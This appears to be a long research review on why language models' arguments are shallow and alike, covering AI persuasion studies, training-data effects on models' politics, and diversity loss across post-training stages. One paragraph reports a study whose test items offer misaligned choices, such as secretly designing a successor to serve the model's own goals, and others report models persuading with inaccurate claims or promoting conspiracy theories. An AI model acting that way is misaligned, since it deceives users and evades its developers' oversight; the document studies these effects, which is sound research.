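In the same study, researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of those 2.3 points. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to training, but if it is even roughly right, the reward model mostly selected for something other than the number of claims. Fine-tuning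 models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

Tailoring arguments to the listener doesn't seem to explain why models out-persuade experts. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that when GPT-4 had personal details about its opponents, it was more persuasive than they were in 64% of the debates that weren't ties. But in the much larger 2025 study, personalisation added less than half a point.

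The persuasive versions were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may come from making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

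In the United States, however, Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested the 2025 study's instruction to supply facts in conversations about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction didn't increase persuasion overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 percentage points to 11. Two issues are a narrow base compared with 707, but the result suggests that telling a model to give more information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. The broader finding about quantity may still hold, since the restricted model did lose its advantage, but the case that claims in particular make models persuasive is weaker than the 89% figure suggests.

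### Persuading a reader and arguing well

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that persuades a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. None of these requires a deep argument. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of persuading a listener, 12 claims would succeed 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time, even if the individual claims were no better. Many ordinary reasons could therefore persuade more people than one good reason with a reply to the main objection.

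The features that make an argument deep may even correlate with less persuasion. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of their study's conversations on the use of ten strategies. Participants' attitudes changed less when the model challenged or rebutted them, and also when it admitted uncertainty or trade-offs. Naming sources and giving numbers made no measurable difference. These are correlations, and the one for rebuttals probably arises partly because a model has more to rebut when a participant resists. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect that training a model on persuasion scores alone would produce more rebuttals or more careful qualifications.

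Listeners are also poor judges of whether an argument is sound. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version without the usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale), even though an automated check classed 91% of the theories as false. They had picked theories they half believed, so they may have been glad to hear them defended.

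When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to debunk them barely changed. This safeguard works because false theories have little true evidence to support them. Contested questions are different because both sides usually have many true facts to cite, and a list of accurate facts can fail to address the central disagreement.

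Models can persuade people in both directions on the same question. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the models argued against whatever the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased support for the policies by 26 percentage points among opponents and reduced it by 12 points among supporters. Both sides of a contested question can have good arguments, so this doesn't show that the arguments were bad. But if the same model can persuade people of opposite positions, its success with one of them isn't much evidence that the position survives its strongest objection.

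People seem to respond to what looks like evidence, and can't easily check it during a 14-minute chat. In the experiments with experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, argues in a commentary that appears in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) that if facts are what persuade people, this is good news for human reasonableness. He is partly right, since people who ignored evidence altogether would not respond to more of it.

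The arguments in these conversations may also have been less shallow than those in the essays. In the experiments on attitudes with expert persuaders, the models had instructions to use facts, whereas the debate essays had to be written without web access and often left out names and dates. A conversation also lets the other person raise objections that the model would not have brought up. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. Replies to objections may account for some of that difference, though a conversation also has more words and holds people's attention for longer.

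Even so, the model only had to satisfy the person it was talking to. The participants were members of the public taking paid online surveys, and they were there to report their own opinions rather than grade the model's reasoning. A philosopher or an election specialist might have challenged the weakest point in its case.

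## Does the training text limit the arguments a model can produce?

A model may omit a specialist's objection because few people have written it down. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text as it occurs, so an argument that appears in a handful of journal articles becomes a much less likely continuation than one that appears on thousands of web pages. Suppose 2% of passages on approval voting mention Alice's dilemma. A model that has learned this frequency will mention the dilemma in about one answer out of 50. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in five answers and 87% in 100.

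Frequency alone doesn't make a model less varied than its text, though. A perfect imitator of the people who wrote for the newspaper debates would be as varied as they were. If five models make the same argument, either the text they learned from is narrower than those debates, or something exaggerates whatever is common. The first is plausible, since editors chose the contributors to differ. A temperature setting, T, below 1 can cause the second, because it replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three arguments become 78%, 20% and 2%, although models apply the setting to tokens rather than whole arguments. Post-training can have a similar effect.

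Musi and colleagues, who object that models treat popularity as if it were truth, call this a built-in *ad populum* fallacy. The label fits loosely, because the fallacy consists of offering popularity as a reason, and a model just writes the popular argument, which may be a good one. Their demonstration suggests that models can go beyond the default answer. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Llama play a panel of critics for the child who wanted a smartphone. When the user wrote that all her friends had new ones, one of Claude's critics called this an appeal to popularity. That textbook objection is hardly rare in training text, but ChatGPT's one-sided default plan contained nothing like it.

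### Do models share the politics of their training text?

If models mostly repeat what is common in their training text, their opinions should follow the balance of opinion in that text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the opinions of Falcon 2, Pythia and a smaller version of Olmo 3 with those in their training texts. They chose these open models because the training texts are public and don't overlap.

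The researchers randomly sampled documents from each collection, about 500,000 from Olmo 3's main pretraining text and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labelling method correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

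Another model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as expanding social welfare or restricting migration. With S documents in support and O opposed, the stance of a collection is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

so 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it give 0.5. To measure the models' stances on the same scale, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. One proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in six wordings with 12 different instructions and 30 repeats.

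| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Main pretraining text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Later, more selective text | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference tuning | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base | Pretraining text | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
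| Pythia, base | Pretraining text | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, including one more comparison for the final Olmo 3 assistant. The correlation is already high for two of the three base models, so preference tuning can't have first produced it. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its result could be due to chance.

Each of these correlations rests on only eight policies, and the eight are not independent. Both the models and the documents mostly support the policies associated with the left and oppose those associated with the right, so almost any left-leaning model would match almost any left-leaning collection. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon's stances would therefore probably match Olmo's training text about as well as Falcon's own, and the data can't show that either model got its views from its own training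 text. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

Correlation also ignores how strongly the documents and the model lean. If the documents lean only slightly for or against each policy (0.1 or −0.1) and the model leans heavily the same way (0.9 or −0.9), the correlation is still 1. So we can't tell from a high correlation whether models exaggerate the majority view, which they would have to do to become less varied than their training text.

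*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) based each correlation on 32 US Supreme Court cases instead of eight policies, and added a comparison with public opinion. The researchers searched five training collections for keywords such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers correlated with the text but not strongly with survey respondents' views, which makes it less likely that models and text agree merely because both resemble public opinion. However, only two of the eight models were trained on exactly the text that the researchers searched, and one of the eight was a version of Llama 3, which had rated the documents.

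Neither study measured depth of argument. The shallow and deep answers on approval voting both support the reform, so a measure of stance would score them the same.

### Experiments that change the text

To show that training text affects a model's answers, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers change. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes an early attempt. Extra training on partisan news and social media moved GPT-2 and another early model politically left or right, though most of the shifts were small.

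Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found larger effects. They took Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, and gave it extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. Every version then went through the same kind of English-language post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time on political questions in Chinese. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. Since the other state-controlled news covered similar events, the extra effect of the scripted articles probably comes from how they present events rather than their subject matter.

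The answers also contained different reasons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, on the grounds that power is concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no, on the grounds that China's socialist system is a form of democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy". The articles had supplied a new reason as well as a new answer, but the reason was shallow because it didn't address the concentration of power. This is a single example, and Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their extra pretraining resembles how companies train commercial models.

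They also found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, share long passages with state-scripted or state-curated news. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reaches 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents come from a known government or news site, so most of the text reached the collection through copies elsewhere. This complicates the charge that models appeal to popularity, because an argument can be common in training text without being popular with people, for example when a government repeats it and censors the replies.

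Waight and colleagues suspect that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text and phrases its key ideas consistently. This would favor slogans, which are easy to repeat often in the same words. Deep arguments would be at a disadvantage even where the training text contains them, because a rebuttal worked out for one particular case is neither repeated often nor phrased consistently.

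In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether text about AI affects how an AI assistant behaves. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly designing a successor to serve the model's own goals instead of its developers'. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%, while adding documents in which they behave badly raised it to 51%.

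So a small share of the text can greatly change a model's choices. The difference remained after identical post-training. Under one prompt, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. But the filtered model chose the misaligned action in nearly a third of cases even with most of the text about AI removed, so models can arrive at a position without many direct examples of it. The good examples also helped on questions for which nobody had written matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

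These questions are about the conduct of AI systems, and the models only picked between two options, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they argue. However, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the synthetic documents only in the last 10% of base training. This suggests that if good arguments turn out to be too rare in training text, a developer might be able to add better ones late in training without starting again.

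Training a model only on old text changes the data more completely. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and confirmed that it predicts descriptions of later events less well. They tested its knowledge and general ability but not its opinions. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), one model trained on Polish text from before 1918 continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is one sample, and the prompt named the topic, but the model reproduced a familiar argument of its time.

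*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a similar model trained on English text from before 1931. Their page on a model-sharing site, talkie-lm, also offers a modern counterpart with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation. An argument first published after 1930 should be missing from the pre-1931 model's training text, so comparing the two could help show whether a model can come up with arguments it has never read. But Luo and colleagues point out that some later text seems to have slipped in, because the pre-1931 model can name the US president in 1936. That model is also weaker in general, so it might miss an argument because it reasons badly. It scored 55.8% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 77.4% for a much smaller modern model.

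### Asking for the missing arguments

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what current models can produce. When they wanted varied essays, they asked each model to write as many as there were human contributors, all in one response, and to make the claims, reasons and structure as different as possible.

In the newspaper debates, individual models recovered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Together, the five models recovered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several writers shared and 67.8% of those that only one writer made. In the debate on cleanliness, where all five models had called for moderation by default, four now argued for better handwashing. Four also traced the American obsession with cleanliness to nineteenth-century social pressures and advertising. Only one model argued that standards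 of hygiene differ between cultures, and only one raised the argument about religious purification.

This is strong evidence against the strict version of the data explanation, at least for main arguments. The models could write these arguments, even though they had not offered them by default. Even when only one person had made an argument, the models together missed it less than a third of the time, and a miss doesn't prove that they couldn't produce it. The average debate had about five contributors, so the five models together wrote roughly 27 essays per debate. An argument with a 3% chance of appearing in any one essay would be absent from 27 independent essays 44% of the time, but would almost certainly appear at least once in 200.

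The milder version, that good arguments are rare in the answers because they are rare in the training text, fits the results better. But Kim and colleagues didn't count how often each argument occurs in training text, and the number of contributors who made it is only a rough substitute. Some arguments are easy to think of, so several people will make them and a model could work them out itself, regardless of how often they appear in its training text.

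Human essays had a unique rate of 65.3%, so only about 35% of their main arguments matched one from up to four other contributors to the same debate. By this rough comparison, a model that recovers half of the human arguments in roughly five varied essays covers more of them than up to four other people do, though editors had picked those people to disagree.

The models' extra variety often came from arguments that no human contributor had made. Depending on the model, only 48% to 60% of the main arguments in the varied newspaper essays matched a contributor's. One essay on cleanliness, for example, argued that obsessive sterilisation isolates people and gets in the way of authentic human connection. An unmatched argument could be a useful discovery or filler, and the matching procedure can't show which.

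Supporting reasons proved harder to vary than positions. Among essays with the same main argument, asking the models for variety raised the share of unique sub-arguments from 9.1% to 22.9%, still far below the 41.0% in people's essays. Gemini's main arguments, however, became more varied than people's (82% unique). A model's argument can therefore lack depth even when its position is unusual, because it may defend that position with the usual reasons. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could reproduce people's rebuttals.

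The models may have memorised some of the recovered arguments, because the newspaper debates are old and may be in the training text. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the six most recent Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, some of which are newer than the training data of three of the five models. In these forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' default ones, so old debates in the training text can't fully explain the gap. Asking for variety still recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. A model can't have copied from a forum it had never seen, but the contributors or other people may have published the same arguments earlier.

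### Tracing an argument to its source

Researchers could settle such doubts if they could find the training documents behind a particular answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested how well existing and new methods can do this for facts. The researchers gave nine models extra training on an invented encyclopaedia, so the article containing each answer was known. They also added decoy articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. The best existing search method scored 37.3 out of 100 for placing the right documents among its top ten, and their own method scored 52.2.

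Arguments should be harder to trace than invented facts because the same reason can appear in different words in thousands of documents, and a page about approval voting may never mention tactical voting. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for open-ended text. It adjusts two copies of the model in opposite directions and looks for the training documents they predict most differently. The results agreed well with results from models retrained from scratch. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. None of these studies traces an argument on a contested question.

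Outsiders usually can't search the training text of commercial models, as the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) also notes. Waight and colleagues instead tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, so those phrases were probably in their training text. The test works because official phrases hardly change from one article to the next. It would be much less useful for detecting a rebuttal, which different writers word differently.

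## At which stage of training do answers become alike?

Models can write many arguments that they don't offer by default, so some part of their training may make those arguments rare. In Olmo 3, most of the loss in variety happens during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them written by other models. A model's answers can therefore become alike before preference tuning begins, and the cause can be text that was never in its pretraining data.

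### Why the checkpoints matter

To find which stage narrows the answers, researchers have to put the same question to the model before and after each stage. But most developers release only the finished assistant, or the assistant and the base model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), for example, compares base and finished versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. This comparison can show that post-training as a whole narrows the answers, but not which stage is responsible. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few models come with a checkpoint for each stage, and names the OLMo family as an exception.

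### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model itself, each version comes from one of three routes:

- The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow.
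- The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples without visible reasoning, from several sources that include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow here too.
- The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and length of training.

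The 15 tasks include mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. The most relevant here is PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics. Each version answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing answers, so the results cover only the final answers a user would read.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. A small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score is

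D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers)

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists point the same way. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. Suppose eight answers all make one point, the other eight all make another, and the two points have a similarity of 0.5. Then 64 pairs have a distance of 0.5, the other 56 have a distance of zero, and D is 32/120, or about 0.27.

The logical diversity score is based on a different model, which estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It is near 0 if the answers imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Five essays for approval voting and five against it might get a low semantic score, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but should get a high logical score.

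### Where the variety goes

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct model first goes through the Think model's fine-tuning, which lowered its variety by 62 points. Its variety then rose by 24 points when it learned from the broader set of examples, and fell by 23 in preference tuning. Preference tuning therefore removed more than a third of the variety that the Instruct model still had, compared with about a tenth in the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues believe the Think model had little variety left to lose. These results show that preference tuning can still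 make answers more alike, but that the size of its effect depends on the model it starts from.

On PRISM, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss on both routes:

| Version | Semantic diversity | Effective number of different answers, out of 16 | Logical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.100 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| Think, after preference tuning | 0.089 | 1.6 | 1.07 |
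| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 0.096 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.367 to 0.400 | 4.2 to 4.6 | 1.06 to 1.09 |

Both finished assistants lose 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. The Instruct model has already lost 65% by the end of fine-tuning, and preference tuning removes another 11 points, which is half its average effect across the 15 tasks. The effective number of answers is easier to interpret than the semantic score, but it is calculated from the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

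The logical scores changed much less. The Think model's answers still contradict one another almost as much as the base model's, so it may be taking different sides in similar language. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different positions or incoherence. The classifier also pairs sentences by their position in each answer, so it may compare sentences about different things.

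The wording became more varied as the meanings converged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for variety of words and phrases in the PRISM answers rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model. Someone who asks the same question twice may therefore not notice that two differently worded answers make the same point.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is suspected of suppressing unusual ideas, though it removed little variety in the RL-Zero models. But it also did little to make them better assistants. On PRISM, a model judge preferred their answers to the base model's in only 52% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. It preferred the finished Think model's answers in 94% and the Instruct model's in 91%.

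### Learning from other models' answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to give each answer about as often as it appears in the training examples. Suppose Alice's dilemma, the tactical objection to approval voting, appears in 10% of a base model's answers but only 1% of the examples, which another model wrote. With enough examples, the objection will appear in about 1% of the fine-tuned model's answers too. This can happen even if nobody prefers answers without the objection and even if it is common in the pretraining text.

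Imitation is therefore a possible cause of shallow argument that neither the pretraining explanation nor the preference-tuning explanation covers. But the models that supply example answers have usually been through preference tuning themselves, as the GPT models had, so a model trained on their answers may pick up the effects of preference tuning even if its developer does none. A study that compares a model before and after its own preference tuning would miss those effects.

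Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the Think model to its having only two teachers, from related lines of training (a teacher is a model whose answers it imitates). Their comparison can't establish this, because the Think and Instruct examples also differ in subject matter and format, and the Instruct model was a retrained Think model. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) varied the source more directly by fine-tuning Llama models on answers from one model, from several models or from people. Models with a single teacher were worse at predicting unseen human text than models with several, which suggests that they had moved further from the way people write. The test set was not made up of arguments, so this is evidence about text in general.

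Training a new model on the outputs of several models may add little over using one if their answers are alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns developers about this because leading models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. For example, if a new model were trained on the five companies' default essays for the newspaper debates, all five essays on a given debate would usually make the same main argument.

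Imitation also seems to determine which side a model takes. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning aligns a model's stances with those in its example answers. Preference tuning on widely used datasets then barely changes these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers built datasets in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference tuning did override what the model had learned earlier.

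### Hiding the reasoning doesn't help

The Think model's answers become only slightly more varied when it skips its written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues began each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. On PRISM, semantic diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. So the sameness comes mostly from what the model learned in training, rather than from reasoning that leads it to the same conclusion each time, and a user can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

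Karouzos and colleagues' results for summaries contradict their broader claim that hiding the reasoning never restores variety. When the model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%, so poor summaries may account for much of the added variety. On PRISM, answers hardly became more varied without the reasoning. They remained nearly as good, and the judge preferred 89% of them to the base model's, compared with 94% with the reasoning.

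The model had not learned to answer without reasoning, so this is an unusual condition for it. The test also doesn't measure how much the reasoning varies. A model could consider Alice's dilemma while reasoning in some runs and still leave it out of every final answer.

### Other models and other measures

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They tested Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion. Each checkpoint answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and later stages raised it only modestly. Nearly the same prompts gave the most uniform answers after fine-tuning and at the end of training. These findings make it less likely that the result for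 Olmo 3 is a quirk of one small model. However, the prompts came from a set known to produce similar answers, which leaves later stages less room to increase the similarity.

The stages don't always divide the loss this way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports how much each stage reduced the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, when OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and preference tuning by 25.6%. Because there was only one model of each size, the reversal could be due to size or to some other difference between the models.

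*The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds hardly any narrowing in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and much more in some other assistants. The researchers grouped ten answers to each of 200 questions by how many words they shared. The base model averaged 9.5 groups, the fine-tuned model 9.0 and the finished assistant 9.3. The apparent conflict with Fortier and colleagues probably arises because the two studies measure different things. Fortier and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models' answers as paraphrases of one another, and ten paraphrases can easily fall into nine groups if the grouping depends on shared words. The rising variety of wording in Olmo 3 also suggests this explanation.

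These figures all describe how much one model repeats itself, but different models also give similar answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages. It was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning reduced the distance between the two models by about a third, even though it makes each model's own answers only slightly more alike. However, the Allen Institute developed both training recipes, and preference tuning might not bring models from rival companies together as much.

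### Does fine-tuning create the sameness or reveal it?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the base model already favours certain answers and that fine-tuning merely reveals this preference. They tested this with metaphors because it is easy to count how often a model compares time to a river. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated subjects, then had it write 100 metaphors each about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. It clearly favoured one metaphor for every subject except hope, although none of these favourites had appeared in the examples.

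Next they added one example for each subject. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the subject, but when it used the sixth most common, that one's share reached only 1% to 12%. An example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model continued to compare time to a river. It began to use the sandwich comparison only after the researchers had included the example five to seven times.

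The base model's most common answers also appeared without any fine-tuning. When Llama continued the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the phrase, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. With the same opening, Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3, a third base model, did so in 76%.

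If arguments work like metaphors, one good example of a rebuttal will have little effect on a model that rarely produces that rebuttal. But the experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning can make answers alike. Seven copies of a sandwich metaphor were enough to change the model's usual output, and Olmo 3 learned from millions of answers by a handful of models. The Instruct model's variety also rose by 24 points when it trained on different examples, so the examples affect how alike the answers are, whatever answers the base model tends to give.

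Some of the answers a base model favours may come from other assistants. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare how base models and assistants continue human texts. They treat davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as their cleanest base model, because newer ones such as Llama may have been trained on text that other models wrote. A model trained on many chatbot replies could have learned that "Sure! Happy to help." comes before a conventional answer. It would still be imitating assistants, but it would have learned to do so during pretraining.

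Fortier and colleagues also report a preliminary result that frequency in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which answers a model converges on, which complicates the pretraining explanation. If the result holds, the number of web pages that mention Alice's dilemma would be a poor guide to how often an assistant will raise it.

### Which of the lost answers were worth keeping?

Some narrowing is useful. If a base model gives eight wrong answers to a sum and a tuned model gives none, the answers are less varied but nothing of value is lost. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test.

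This was possible only for the six tasks with checkable answers. On PRISM, a base model's 16 answers might include four good arguments, or one good argument and several off-topic answers. The judge's strong preference for the tuned models' answers suggests that many of the answers lost in tuning were bad, but it doesn't show whether tuning also removed any rare, good arguments.

Similarity scores can't settle this either. Qiu and colleagues had people rate how close 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and embedding similarity correlated with those ratings at only 0.42. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it three out of five for closeness in meaning. Embedding similarity mostly reflects shared subject and themes, so two answers on approval voting could score as nearly identical even if only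 one of them replies to Alice's dilemma. None of these studies included human ratings of the arguments at each stage of training.

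## Does preference tuning favour mainstream and hedged arguments?

Supervised fine-tuning removes most of the variety in Olmo 3's answers, but preference tuning may still affect which arguments remain, because it trains a model to write more of whatever raters and reward models score highly. Reward models and model judges tend to score common arguments above rare ones, and training can turn even a slight bias into a large one. There is much less evidence that they favour hedged arguments.

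### How a small preference grows

Preference tuning usually balances the reward of a model's answers against a penalty for leaving its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, combine them in one quantity to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The model that does best by this measure has the probabilities

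p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here y is an answer and r(y) its reward, as in the earlier formula, but a larger β now means a weaker penalty.

The exponential comes from comparing two answers, a and b. At the optimum, moving a little probability from b to a can't improve the total, so the gain in reward must equal the added penalty:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) × [log(p_new(a)/p_base(a)) − log(p_new(b)/p_base(b))]

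Multiplying by β and removing the logarithms shows that the new odds of a against b equal the old odds times exp(β × the reward gap).

Suppose a base model gives a familiar argument for approval voting in 60% of its answers and an unusual one in 40%, and the familiar one earns 0.2 more reward. Developers often use the Bradley–Terry model to link rewards to comparisons, as Elle (2025) does in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Under this model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the familiar argument 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%, of the time. If β is 10, the odds of the familiar argument rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(10 × 0.2), or about 11, and the tuned model gives it in about 92% of its answers.

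| β | Share of the familiar argument if 55% of raters prefer it | Share of the familiar argument if 55% prefer the unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 17% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.4% |

Raters who are almost evenly divided can therefore produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Dierking and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers pool comparisons from many people and a slight majority holds one view. Direct preference optimization targets the same optimum, so the argument applies there too.

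The last column shows that the formula itself doesn't favour familiar arguments. If raters slightly preferred the unusual argument, tuning would make it dominant instead. Whether preference tuning favours mainstream arguments therefore depends on which arguments raters prefer and reward models score higher.

How much a real preference grows is hard to predict. Only the product of β and the reward gap matters, and the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains. A gap of 0.2 may therefore be large for one reward model and negligible for another. Training also often stops well short of the optimum.

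### What six evaluators prefer

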